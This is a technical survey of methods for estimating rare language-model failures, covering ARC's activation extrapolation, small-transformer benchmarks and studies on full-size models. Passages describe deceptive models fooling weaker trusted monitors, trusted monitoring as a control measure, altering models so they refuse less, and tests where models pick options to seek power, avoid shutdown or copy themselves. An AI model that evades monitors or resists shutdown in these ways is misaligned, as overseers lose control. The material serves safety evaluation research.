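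Activation extrapolation can estimate the probability that a model will output a forbidden token, even if nobody has ever seen it do so. Suppose researchers run the model on many ordinary inputs and subtract the highest logit from the forbidden token's logit each time. The difference averages −10, with a standard deviation of 2, and the model would output the token if the difference reached zero. If the differences follow a bell curve, zero is five standard deviations above the average, and the probability of reaching it is about 3 in 10 million. Training that moves the average to −12 without changing the standard deviation lowers the estimate to about one in a billion.

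Xu describes an adversarial version of this. A red team adjusts the mean and spread of a Gaussian input distribution to maximize the estimate, and the developers then train the model to lower it. The red team only has to find a dangerous distribution, which should be easier than finding a dangerous input. Matolcsi considers the general idea promising, even with much simpler tools than ARC envisions. Developers wouldn't have to trust the estimate as a probability, provided that lowering it made the model safer.

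Training a model to lower the estimate might not make it safer. In the forbidden-token example, training could lower the average difference on ordinary inputs but leave a 2032 branch untouched, because no ordinary input activates it. The estimate would fall by a factor of about 290 while the danger stayed the same. Matolcsi warns of this as Goodharting, or optimizing a measure until it no longer tracks what it was supposed to measure. Xu also said in the discussion that it's harder to know whether estimates are reasonable once you train against them. Adversarial training is less exposed to this problem because each of its examples is an input on which the model actually set off the detector.

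### Objections to the goal

A second commenter on the Alignment Research Center's post doubted that the problem needed solving in this form. Developers could use a weaker, trusted model to check the stronger model's outputs, an approach known as trusted monitoring. The commenter argued that if C is just one pass through such a model, monitoring already deals with most of the issues. Xu replied that monitoring catches bad actions as they happen, which helps only if there is something safe to do instead, and that it doesn't give developers a model they expect to be safe in the first place. The commenter accepted that suppressing catastrophes in advance would be valuable when there was no time to retrain the model on whatever the monitor caught.

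The commenter then asked whether an unreliable monitor would be an equally unreliable detector. Xu agreed that C would have to be reasonably robust, but thought that a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of catching any particular catastrophe might be enough. A monitor that weak would be useless for blocking bad actions, but an estimator could in principle still use it. A catastrophe with a probability of 10⁻¹² would trigger C with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, which may be well above the rate at which a harmless model triggers it. The estimator would, however, have to handle even smaller probabilities.

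Xu's default plan is to use a weaker, trusted model for C as well. It could spend longer on each action than the stronger model did, question the stronger model about the action's parts, run experiments and flag whatever it didn't understand. He sees two ways this could fail. The weaker model may have no chance of recognizing some catastrophic actions, and a deceptive model that knew of them could appear benign. Or some harmless actions may set off false alarms, much as altered images fool image classifiers. If those false alarms are more common than a deceptive model's mistakes, the estimate can't separate good models from bad ones. ARC hopes eventually to tell whether an action looks harmless because it is harmless or because a model chose it to look that way. It hasn't made this a priority because it thinks it is more likely to fail at estimation than at defining what to estimate.

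Both C and the systems people worry about may be much more complicated than a single network. A chatbot runs its network once for every token it writes, so a 50-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens passes through 50,000 layers, choosing a token after every 50. The second commenter thought that methods designed for a single pass would fail because of these abrupt choices. Xu guessed that the gap was "probably not that bad", because estimating for a single pass would already require understanding the concepts the network was using.

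He also expected real detectors to combine networks with scientific literature and Python programs. One of his suggestions was to replace each program's output with the model's predictions of that output. When an audience member raised a similar concern about complex, interactive threats, Hilton agreed that a usable method would have to handle all of this, and that it sounded "scarily ambitious".

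Matolcsi goes further and doubts that such estimates are possible at all. He asks how anyone could work out the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, writes at least 100 words and ends with a threat to kill the user. A story could reach that ending in a huge number of unlikely ways. If the model can also search the internet, the estimate has to cover whatever it might find there.

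He also objects to using the estimates as forecasts of ordinary misbehavior. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in 8 of every trillion prompts. If they always occur together, the rate is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. How often they occur together depends on the people who write the prompts, so researchers can't find it by studying the model's weights.

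Matolcsi says ARC usually replies that an estimate only has to be as good as the model's own knowledge. If a model has learned that unkind prompts tend to be untrue, that information is somewhere in its weights, and the estimator should use it. Matolcsi finds this reasonable for catching a scheming model, but of little use for predicting random misbehavior, which the model probably can't predict either. He also says that after a year at ARC he still couldn't explain what it means for an estimator to know as much as the training process does.

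A researcher who had returned to ARC wrote in a comment on another post in the series, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, that ARC had much clearer answers to most of that post's questions in 2026 than in 2025, though Matolcsi might not find them comforting. Matolcsi accepts that a scheming model may have its own estimate of how likely its signal is to appear, and that extracting this estimate would be very useful. But he sees that as a problem of getting a model to reveal what it believes, and he doesn't see how calculations over a distribution of inputs would help.

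## Benchmark experiments on small transformers

Wu and Hilton built a benchmark to test simple methods for estimating rare model behavior, and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Importance sampling performed best. In 2026, Parulekar and Liu reused the benchmark with a new estimator and a new scoring method, and importance sampling came last.

### The test

Wu and Hilton used three transformers (the kind of network behind modern language models) with 1, 2 and 4 layers. The rare event occurs when a model, given a random string as input, assigns its highest logit to a particular target token.

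The strings come from eight input distributions. One produces hexadecimal characters, another produces fragments of Python code that end in a colon, and a third produces English words in no grammatical order. A fourth produces "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by a jumble of capital letters and punctuation. In all eight, the tokens at different positions are independent of each other.

For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton randomly picked 256 targets from the tokens whose frequency in the 2³² ground-truth runs was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. On the hexadecimal strings, the 2-layer and 4-layer models had only 159 and 135 tokens in that range, so the benchmark has about 5,900 targets in all. The targets are ordinary, harmless tokens. Each estimator was limited to 2¹⁶ model calls.

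### Searching for inputs

Two of the four estimators are importance samplers, and they differ in how they build q, the distribution that favors the target.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) adjusts each position in the string separately:

qᵢ(x) ∝ pᵢ(x) · exp(sᵢ(x)/T)

Here pᵢ(x) is the original probability of token x at position i. The score sᵢ(x) is a gradient-based estimate of how much x at that position raises the target's logit, averaged over strings drawn from q. A lower temperature T gives the scores more influence. Suppose 1,000 tokens are equally likely at some position and one of them has a score 6.9 higher than the rest. At T = 1, that token's weight relative to the others is multiplied by exp(6.9) ≈ 1,000, so the sampler draws it about half the time. At T = 10, its relative weight only doubles.

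ITGIS can't represent combinations of tokens. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary of the experiments, gives the example of a target whose logit is high only when the last two tokens are identical. If, at each position, every token has the same average effect on the logit, the scores are flat and can't guide the sampler.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole string instead:

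q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(Mₜ(x)/T)

where Mₜ(x) is the target's logit on string x. There are far too many strings to list their probabilities, so MHIS takes a random walk through them. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit strings in proportion to q in the long run. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposals from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding jailbreaks. The walk can handle interactions between tokens, but it may spend its whole budget near one kind of triggering input and miss the others.

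### Recombining activations

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) estimates the probability of a target output without searching for an input that triggers it. It runs the model on n random strings and records, for each string, the 512 activations that the model then converts into logits. It splits each set of activations into two parts, a and b, and pairs every a with every b, including parts from different strings. This produces n² synthetic sets from n runs. The estimate is the share of these sets that would give the target the highest logit.

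If a target wins only when both parts are unusually large, and each part is independently large in 10 of 1,000 samples, the true probability is 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. Naive sampling averages 0.1 hits per 1,000 runs, so it usually finds none. QLD combines every a with every b, which gives a million pairs. The 10 large a's and 10 large b's form 100 of those pairs, so QLD estimates 100 in a million, which matches the true probability.

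QLD would count the same 100 pairs even if the parts were not independent:

| How the large parts occur | True probability | QLD's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Always on the same strings | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Never on the same string | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |

In the middle row, QLD's estimate is 100 times too low. Naive sampling would have done better, since 10 of the 1,000 runs produced the target. In the bottom row, QLD gives a false alarm, because the target can't occur.

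QLD whitens the activations, which means rescaling and rotating them until no two coordinates are correlated. But uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Suppose 1% of strings push both parts to an extreme, and each part is equally likely to go very high or very low, whatever the other does. The correlation is then zero. Each part is very high on 0.5% of strings, so QLD estimates the chance that both are very high as one in 40,000. The true chance is one in 400, because the same strings push both parts to an extreme.

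The choice of split also matters. Part a is the component of the activations along one direction, and part b is the rest. Wu and Hilton used the direction of the shortest whitened vector that makes the model output the target, which is roughly the least unusual set of activations that would do so. They needed the two parts to contribute about equally to the event's rarity. If a one-in-a-billion event splits evenly, each part has a probability of about one in 32,000, and 65,536 runs should contain each about twice. If it splits into one in ten million and one in a hundred, the runs will almost certainly miss the rarer part, leaving QLD with no sample of it to recombine.

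When the split is even, squaring the sample size helps considerably. The budget of 2¹⁶ runs yields 2³² pairs, as many as the runs used to compute the ground truth. However, Wu and Hilton found that QLD's performance leveled off as they gave it more samples. Extra samples reduce random error but not the error from dependence between a and b, so the plateau suggests that dependence was the main obstacle.

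The fourth estimator, Gaussian Logit Difference, is a baseline that fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, as in the earlier example of the forbidden token.

### Scoring an estimate of one in a billion

With ordinary squared error, most of the benchmark would barely affect the score. Estimating zero for a one-in-a-billion target gives a squared error of 10⁻¹⁸, while being 10% off on a one-in-100,000 target gives 10⁻¹², which is a million times larger.

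Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate e:

loss = p/e − ln(p/e) − 1

The Itakura–Saito loss is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, and 6.7 for one ten times too low, so it penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. It is also a proper scoring rule, which means that an estimator can't improve its expected score by reporting a rate other than the one it expects. If a tester thinks a rate is equally likely to be one in 100,000 or one in a billion, the expected rate is about one in 200,000, and reporting that rate minimizes the expected loss. Under squared error on a logarithmic scale, the best answer would be one in ten million, which is 50 times lower.

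The trouble is zero. An estimate of zero for a target that does occur has infinite loss, and the importance samplers often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore passed every estimate x through a correction,

x → a·xᶜ + b,

and scored the result. They chose a, b and c separately for each method, model and distribution to minimize the loss, testing each target with constants fitted to the others.

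This correction can compensate for large errors. If a method overestimates everything by a factor of 500, its score doesn't suffer, because the fit sets a to 1/500. If a method returns zero for half of the targets, the correction replaces each zero with b, which will be a sensible estimate for the targets the method tends to miss. The corrected score therefore measures whether the raw estimates carry information about which targets are rarer and by how much, which is reasonable when comparing research prototypes. But fitting a, b and c requires the true probabilities, which a tester who needs an estimator won't have.

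After the correction, both importance samplers beat QLD, and QLD beat the Gaussian baseline, which was barely better than the best constant guess. Naive sampling also amounts to a constant guess here, since its estimates are all zero and the correction turns each of them into b. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. The Alignment Research Center thinks this is because a linear approximation fits larger models less well and their behavior depends more on how tokens interact. The ranking of the methods also varied a fair amount between distributions.

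The Alignment Research Center says that more advanced importance samplers, such as twisted sequential Monte Carlo, might have outperformed the two it tested. It says it didn't implement them because it was more interested in activation extrapolation. Parulekar and Liu later found a bug in the public code for QLD, and QLD's results improved when they fixed it. The routine that searches for the shortest vector was supposed to accept vectors that violated its constraints by a tiny amount, but it rejected vectors that satisfied them by a small margin.

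### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Parulekar and Liu's estimator adapts multilevel splitting, the technique from Open Philanthropy's wish list that replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones. Each step in the series is a threshold on a score that measures how close a case is to the rare event. Physicists were using the technique by 1951 to estimate how many particles pass through a barrier.

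Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, applied this to neural networks. Their procedure starts with 10,000 random inputs and sets the first threshold so that the top tenth pass. It discards the rest and copies the survivors until there are 10,000 again. To make the copies differ, it moves each one through 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the threshold. Then it sets the next threshold and repeats. If each level used 10,000 fresh samples, its 10% estimate would have a relative error of about 3%, and multiplying nine such estimates to get one in a billion would give an error of about 9%. The real error is larger because copies of the same survivor stay somewhat alike.

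Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of the network's 500 safety properties could be violated, and splitting found violations of all 172. Naive sampling with ten billion inputs missed eight of the rarest and took about three minutes per property, compared with about three seconds for splitting. On an image classifier with about two million parameters, splitting also agreed with naive sampling wherever naive sampling was feasible.

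Splitting depends on a score that rises as inputs get closer to failure. For example, an input halfway to a collision gets an intermediate score, and small changes can move it closer. If a model misbehaves only on an exact password, and a nearly correct password has no effect on the score, splitting has no intermediate scores to guide it. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss violations confined to a tiny region.

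Text poses a further problem because it has no small steps. You can brighten a pixel by 1%, but you can't move 1% of the way from "tree" to "rock". Parulekar and Liu therefore run the splitting on activations, in a method they call Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS):

1. Run the model on 65,536 random strings, record the activations from the final layer, and whiten them.
2. Choose a distribution to describe them. They treat the 512 whitened coordinates as independent and give each a Student-t distribution, which resembles a bell curve but allows more extreme values.
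3. Score any set of activations by how far the target's logit is above the highest of the others. The target wins when the score reaches zero.
4. Move a population of 2,000 points toward zero, one threshold at a time, with 900 small steps per point at each level.
5. Multiply the fractions that survived each level.

The gradient in the method's name comes from the distribution chosen in step 2. It nudges the points back toward typical activations while the thresholds push them toward the target. Parulekar and Liu tuned the method on targets with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, which a tester could measure by ordinary sampling. Following Wu and Hilton's setup, they developed the method on four of the distributions and finalized it before running it on the other four.

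GA-AMLS drops QLD's recombination, but its step 2 still assumes that the coordinates are independent. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge this and argue that the assumption is at least explicit and easy to replace. GA-AMLS uses the same number of full-model runs as QLD, so the two are equal under Wu and Hilton's budget, but it takes 300 to 400 times as long for each target. It also takes roughly three to seven times as long as the importance samplers.

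### A loss that stays finite

To score estimates without Wu and Hilton's correction, Parulekar and Liu needed a loss that could cope with zero. Their Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss adds up a penalty over every probability t between the truth p and the estimate e:

∫ from p to e of (t − p) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt

They then weight each target so that the same relative error counts about equally at every level of rarity. The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. With ε = 0, setting α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss exactly, and α = 1.5 treats errors in both directions alike. For an estimate wrong by a factor of m, the loss at α = 1.5 is 2√m + 2/√m − 4. The losses for some typical errors, ignoring ε, are:

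| Size of error | α = 1.5, either direction | α = 2, too high | α = 2, too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.0 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| 100 times | 16 | 3.6 | 94 |
| 1,000 times | 59 | 5.9 | 992 |

Parulekar and Liu's appendices give the average loss of each method on each model, with no correction applied to the estimates:

| α | Layers | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
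| 1.5 | 2 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| 2 | 1 | 83,800 | 312,000 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 | 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,020 | 20,500 |
| 2 | 4 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,550 |

At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS clearly outperforms QLD on two models and performs about the same on the third. At α = 2, QLD's loss is 5 to 85 times lower than GA-AMLS's. Both halves of the table use the same estimates and differ only in the penalty.

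The reversal happens because the two methods make different errors. QLD almost always overestimates, especially for the rarest targets. GA-AMLS is more accurate overall, but its errors vary more from target to target, and a few of its estimates are far too low. At α = 2, those few are enough to cause the reversal. A method that is perfect on 255 targets and too low by a factor of 100,000 on one more has an average loss of about 390. The hexadecimal strings account for more than 90% of each method's loss on the 2-layer model.

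Parulekar and Liu conclude that the right estimator depends on its use. Auditors checking for catastrophic risk might prefer QLD because it overestimates, while a team worried about false alarms might prefer GA-AMLS. This is reasonable, but a tester who knows that an estimator is biased upward can divide its estimates by a typical error, and one who wants caution can multiply them instead. Scatter in the estimates is harder to correct, and GA-AMLS has more of it than QLD.

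The most serious underestimates seem to come from the assumed shape of the tail. Parulekar and Liu reran GA-AMLS on 12 hexadecimal targets for the 2-layer model, using different distributions in step 2. With a normal distribution, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. With the Student-t distribution they had chosen, one was, and with an even heavier-tailed version, none were. The choice made much less difference on two other sets of strings. Twelve targets is a small sample, but the estimates for them depended heavily on the assumed tail, and 65,536 ordinary strings provide little evidence about which tail is right in the region where the target wins.

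More compute wouldn't fix these errors, because each method gives nearly the same wrong answer every time it runs on the same target. When Parulekar and Liu repeated runs, the variation between runs made up at most 1.2% of the total variance in the errors.

### Importance sampling without the correction

Parulekar and Liu's tables reverse Wu and Hilton's ranking of importance sampling above QLD. QLD has a lower average loss than both importance samplers on all three models at both values of α. At α = 2, its loss is lower than theirs in all 24 combinations of model and distribution. At α = 1.5, this is true in 22 of the 24, and ITGIS has the lowest loss in the other two, which are the 1-layer and 2-layer models on a distribution labeled "icl".

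The original ranking is the main experimental evidence that searching for inputs works better than extrapolating from activations. If importance sampling performs best only after someone fills in its zeros using the true answers, the ranking is little help in choosing a method for a model whose failure rates are unknown.

But the new ranking also has problems. A bug in QLD's code was fixed between the two studies, and the tables combine the effect of that fix with the effect of removing the correction, so they can't show how much each contributed. The size of the penalty for an estimate of zero is also a choice. At α = 1.5, with the ε used for the table, the penalty is about 3,400 for a target with a probability of one in 100,000, about 330 at one in ten million, and about 30 at one in a billion. Parulekar and Liu report that the importance samplers' losses fall steeply as ε grows, and that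 their position relative to the other methods shifts at the largest ε values tested.

The penalty is so small for the rarest targets that an estimator that always answered zero would beat QLD. For targets that appeared between 5 and 19 times in the ground-truth runs, QLD's average loss at α = 1.5 is between 95 and 139, depending on the model. It would have the same loss if every estimate were wrong by a factor of about 2,500 to 5,000. Always answering zero would give an average loss between 33 and 69. The importance samplers' poor averages must therefore come mostly from the more common targets, where the penalty for a zero is much larger.

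A constant guess is an even harder baseline to beat. Every target lies between one in a billion and one in 100,000, so a constant answer of one in ten million would never be off by more than a factor of 100. Its loss at α = 1.5 could not exceed 16.2 on any target. The best average loss in the table is 17.3, so all four methods did worse on this measure than the constant guess, which requires no information about the model.

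That person has an unfair advantage, because they know the range from which Wu and Hilton picked the targets. A real tester wouldn't know whether to guess one in ten million or one in 10³⁰. Wu and Hilton's results also show that, once corrected, the importance samplers and QLD beat a constant. Together, the two sets of scores suggest that these methods rank the targets by rarity with some accuracy, but that their estimates of the actual probabilities are very unreliable.

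For a fairer correction, testers could fit a and c on tokens common enough to count directly, just as Parulekar and Liu tuned GA-AMLS, and then apply them to the rare targets. This would use only information available in practice. It would remove only part of QLD's bias, because QLD's overestimates grow as targets get rarer. It wouldn't fix importance sampling's zero estimates, because the replacement value b depends on how rare the missed targets are.

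### Noise, and what the benchmark leaves out

The ground truth has a relative error of about 48% at a probability of one in a billion. An error of that size changes a probability by a factor of about 1.5, which is too small to explain the large differences between methods, because the estimators are often wrong by factors of ten to several thousand. It does affect close comparisons. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the fewest hits, GA-AMLS lost its consistent advantage over QLD at α = 1.5, especially on the 2-layer model. The advantage of GA-AMLS is largest on the rarest targets and persists among those with 50 to 199 hits, where the noise is at most 14%. On targets with at least 2,000 hits, QLD is better on the 2-layer and 4-layer models.

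All of the targets occur, because Wu and Hilton picked them from tokens they had counted. This favors QLD and GA-AMLS, which tend to give a positive estimate whether or not a triggering input exists. The benchmark has no impossible targets, so it can't be used to measure how often the activation methods would raise false alarms about something that never happens. Such false alarms are the main concern for a developer trying to tell a safe model from one that fails once in a trillion uses.

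QLD and GA-AMLS can give a positive estimate even when no string produces the target, because both count activations that may not correspond to any text. The model's activations on real strings are scattered points in a 512-dimensional space, and the region where the model outputs the target may contain none of them. QLD can land in that region by combining halves of two different strings, and GA-AMLS can move into it. Parulekar and Liu try to limit this by keeping the points near typical activations, but they call the gap between activations and text a fundamental limitation of activation-space methods. Importance sampling doesn't have this weakness, because when it gives a positive estimate, it can also supply a string that produces the target.

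Single tokens are also an unrealistic kind of misbehavior. As the Alignment Research Center points out, a developer worried about one token could block it with a filter, and the behaviors that matter probably involve long outputs or a series of actions. QLD's arithmetic is fast because a single-token event depends only on the final activations and a simple comparison of logits, but there is no such shortcut for a behavior like writing a workable plan for a weapon.

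Of the importance samplers, ITGIS works only with independent tokens, and MHIS is much easier to implement with them. QLD and the Gaussian baseline need only samples, so they would run unchanged on ordinary prompts, but nobody knows whether they would be as accurate there. The models are also tiny, and Parulekar and Liu say nobody has tested whether their distribution would fit the activations of a modern model.

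QLD and GA-AMLS also use only the activations in a model's final layer and don't examine how earlier layers produced them. They would miss the branch in the 2032 model, which no ordinary string activates. The benchmark did not include the kind of estimator Xu hopes for, which would follow the computation through the layers.

Meanwhile, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a relative of splitting to larger models. The method works with partly written responses instead of invented activations, and uses the model's internal representations to decide which responses to continue.

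## Experiments on full-size language models

The benchmark on small transformers counts a failure when the model picks one particular token. Since 2025, researchers have also estimated rates of failures that span a whole answer, such as instructions for a crime, in models with billions of parameters. Some methods vary the prompt, some hold the prompt fixed and vary the model's random choice of words, and one varies both.

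### Forecasting from a small set of queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Erik Jones of Anthropic and colleagues forecast how a model will respond to between 10,000 and 500,000 queries after testing it on 100 to 1,000. They use each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the behavior being tested for. A query that nearly always gets a refusal may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, so it can be informative even if testers never see it produce the behavior.

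The forecast depends on how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as queries are added. According to extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, the highest of many random draws tends toward one of three families of distribution under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family. They convert each elicitation probability p to a score ψ = −log(−log p). If the assumption holds, the share S of queries that score above ψ follows a straight line at the high end:

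log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the worst of n queries, they set S to 1/n, solve for ψ, and convert the result back to a probability.

The line implies that each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of p by the same factor. Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. The exponent of the highest probability should then fall to about 2.7 (one in 460) for 10,000 queries and about 1.8 (one in 60) for 100,000.

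Jones and colleagues give an informal reason to expect a Gumbel tail. A language model's loss (the negative log of the probability it gives to the right text) falls predictably as developers train it with more computation. Trying more queries is also a kind of search, so they expect the log probability of the best query to improve in a similar way.

They tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The models under test were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. As a baseline, the researchers fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The average errors, in orders of magnitude, were:

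| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among n queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure in n queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the forecasts in the first row were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 2,500. Larger test sets reduced the average error from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000. The line underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

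Most of these experiments define the behavior as one exact sentence containing the harmful information. The researchers can then compute the elicitation probability from a single run of the model by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the sentence's tokens. If the sentence has ten tokens and the model gives each a 10% chance, the sentence's probability is one in ten billion. But the model could give the same information in many other words, so the probability of one sentence may be far below the probability of a harmful answer.

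Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers per query and counting those that contained a keyword indicating the behavior. The average error for the worst query was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. However, a query can get a nonzero score only if at least one sampled answer contains the keyword, so this version works only if the behavior is fairly common on some test queries.

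They also forecast misaligned actions, using 100,000 system prompts (developers' standing instructions to a model) that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities. The model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. When no system prompt in the test set raised the probability of the bad option above 50%, the forecast of the highest probability in the larger set was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the bell-curve forecast.

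The largest deployments in these experiments were about a thousand times the size of the test set. Forecasting for a billion queries from a test of 1,000 means extrapolating a thousand times further than anyone has checked. The method also assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries, and the researchers point out that adversaries may adapt their queries.

### Sampling from an altered model

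Angell and colleagues hold one request fixed and estimate the chance that a model's answer to it is harmful. They first show that a single answer is weak evidence of whether a model will ever answer a request harmfully. They took 313 harmful requests with no jailbreaks and sampled 10,000 answers to each. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the top-scoring token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When its answers were sampled randomly, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 18%.

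Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful, and its mistakes could account for part of the increase. If a judge wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000, then 63% of requests will have at least one answer labeled harmful when each is sampled 10,000 times, even if the model always refuses. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges are fallible.

To avoid sampling so many answers, they use importance sampling. They shift the model's activations as it writes so that it refuses less often, sample answers from this altered model, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences between the models accumulate. If the altered model makes every token 5% more likely, the two probabilities of a 200-token answer differ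 by a factor of about 17,000. Some answers then get enormous weights and others almost none, which makes the estimate unstable.

Angell and colleagues keep the altered model close to the original in two ways. They mix some of the original model's token probabilities into the altered model's, which also ensures that the altered model can produce any answer the original can. They can also switch back to the original model after a set number of tokens, so that all later ratios equal one. They use a tenth of the requests to choose how strongly to alter the model, how much of the original to mix in and when to switch back, and apply the same settings to every request.

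They report matching brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, including estimates of rates around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They compared the methods on five models with up to about 14 billion parameters. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts, they found their method about as accurate as naive sampling, or more accurate, with the largest gains where the behavior was rarest.

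The brute-force estimates come from 10,000 samples, so the smallest nonzero estimate is one in 10,000, based on a single answer. Angell and colleagues leave out requests where brute force found nothing, which skews the comparison at low rates. If a request's true rate is one in 100,000, brute force finds nothing about 90% of the time, and the request is dropped. The rest of the time, the brute-force estimate is at least one in 10,000, so a correct estimate from importance sampling would look at least ten times too low.

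Some of the estimates are far below that range. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated rate was 5 in a trillion, too low for any brute-force run to confirm. Of 25 harmless-looking rewrites of the same request, the worst had an estimated rate of 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times higher. The exact ratio is unreliable because the lower figure is unverified, but the researchers confirmed by ordinary sampling that the rewrites with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner.

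This sensitivity to wording is a problem for anyone who wants one failure rate for a model. Angell and colleagues respond by combining their method with the kind of forecast that Jones and colleagues make. If a share F of queries has a harm probability below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds it is

1 − Fⁿ.

They estimated F on 30% of about 7,700 rewritten requests and accurately predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. This was much easier than forecasting from 1,000 queries to 90,000, because the larger set was only a little over twice the size of the smaller one.

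The method requires the model's weights. The researchers acknowledge support from Open Philanthropy, among many other funders, but don't name the funding call. The UK's AI Security Institute also gave them a grant for the work.

### Changing the weights to reach rarer events

Angell and colleagues need examples of harmful behavior to build and tune their altered model. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) try to work without such examples. They retrain a copy of the model so that the rare event becomes common, sample answers from the copy, and reweight those answers to match the original model's probabilities.

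Almost none of the early samples contain the event, so training uses a surrogate, a score that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. For example, if the event is an AI agent gaining elevated permissions and then deleting data, the surrogate could reward any delete command. Many of the rewarded answers won't involve elevated permissions, but the exact definition of the event filters those out later. Missing some of the ways the event can happen is much worse than rewarding too many answers, because the trained copy may then almost never produce the event in those ways.

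Yang and colleagues derive a formula for how large the error will be. If the copy produces the event with probability r, the squared relative error of an estimate from N samples is on average

(1/N) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r],

where D measures how unevenly training raised the probabilities of the different answers that count as the event. With r = 0.5, D = 0 and 100 samples, the error is 10%. With D = 20 it is 64%. Pushing the copy harder toward the event raises r but usually raises D too, so they add a penalty for departing from the original model and adjust its strength during training.

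They tested the method on more than 300 events in GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). In most of the tests, the event is that a particular token appears anywhere in the output. They can get reliable ground truth for such events, even at one in a billion, because the model assigns the token a probability at every step, whether or not it picks that token. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate from a single ordinary run. For example, if the model gives the token a chance of one in ten billion at each of ten steps, the run's estimate is one in a billion.

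With training compute included, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as naive sampling for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, averaged over events.

These are the rarest events for which anyone has checked an importance sampler on whole outputs. But the events are again rare tokens, not harmful answers, and the method used to compute the ground truth would estimate their probabilities better than importance sampling does. The surrogate was also unusually good because it rewarded the target token's own probability. Yang and colleagues chose these events so that they could check their estimates, and they concede that it is hard to construct events that are realistic, rare and verifiable.

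### Extrapolating between two models

Pernice and Aranguri, in the 2026 post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also use a less safe version of the model, but they extrapolate from it instead of reweighting its answers. (A rollout is one complete generated answer.) They used Qwen 3 4B and a version that someone had altered so that it rarely refuses. At each token, they blend the two models' logits:

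blended logits = α · original + (1 − α) · altered

The blend ranges from the altered model at α = 0 to the original at α = 1. The researchers sample answers at several values of α, record how often the blend complies with a harmful request, and plot the logarithm of that rate against α. They find that the points lie close to a straight line where the rate is below 50%, and extend that line to α = 1.

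A simple case shows why a line is plausible. Suppose the first token settles whether the model refuses. The original model's logit for refusing is 12 higher than its logit for complying, while the altered model's is 4 lower. The blend's lead for refusing is then 16α − 4, and the chance of complying is

1 / (1 + e^(16α − 4)).

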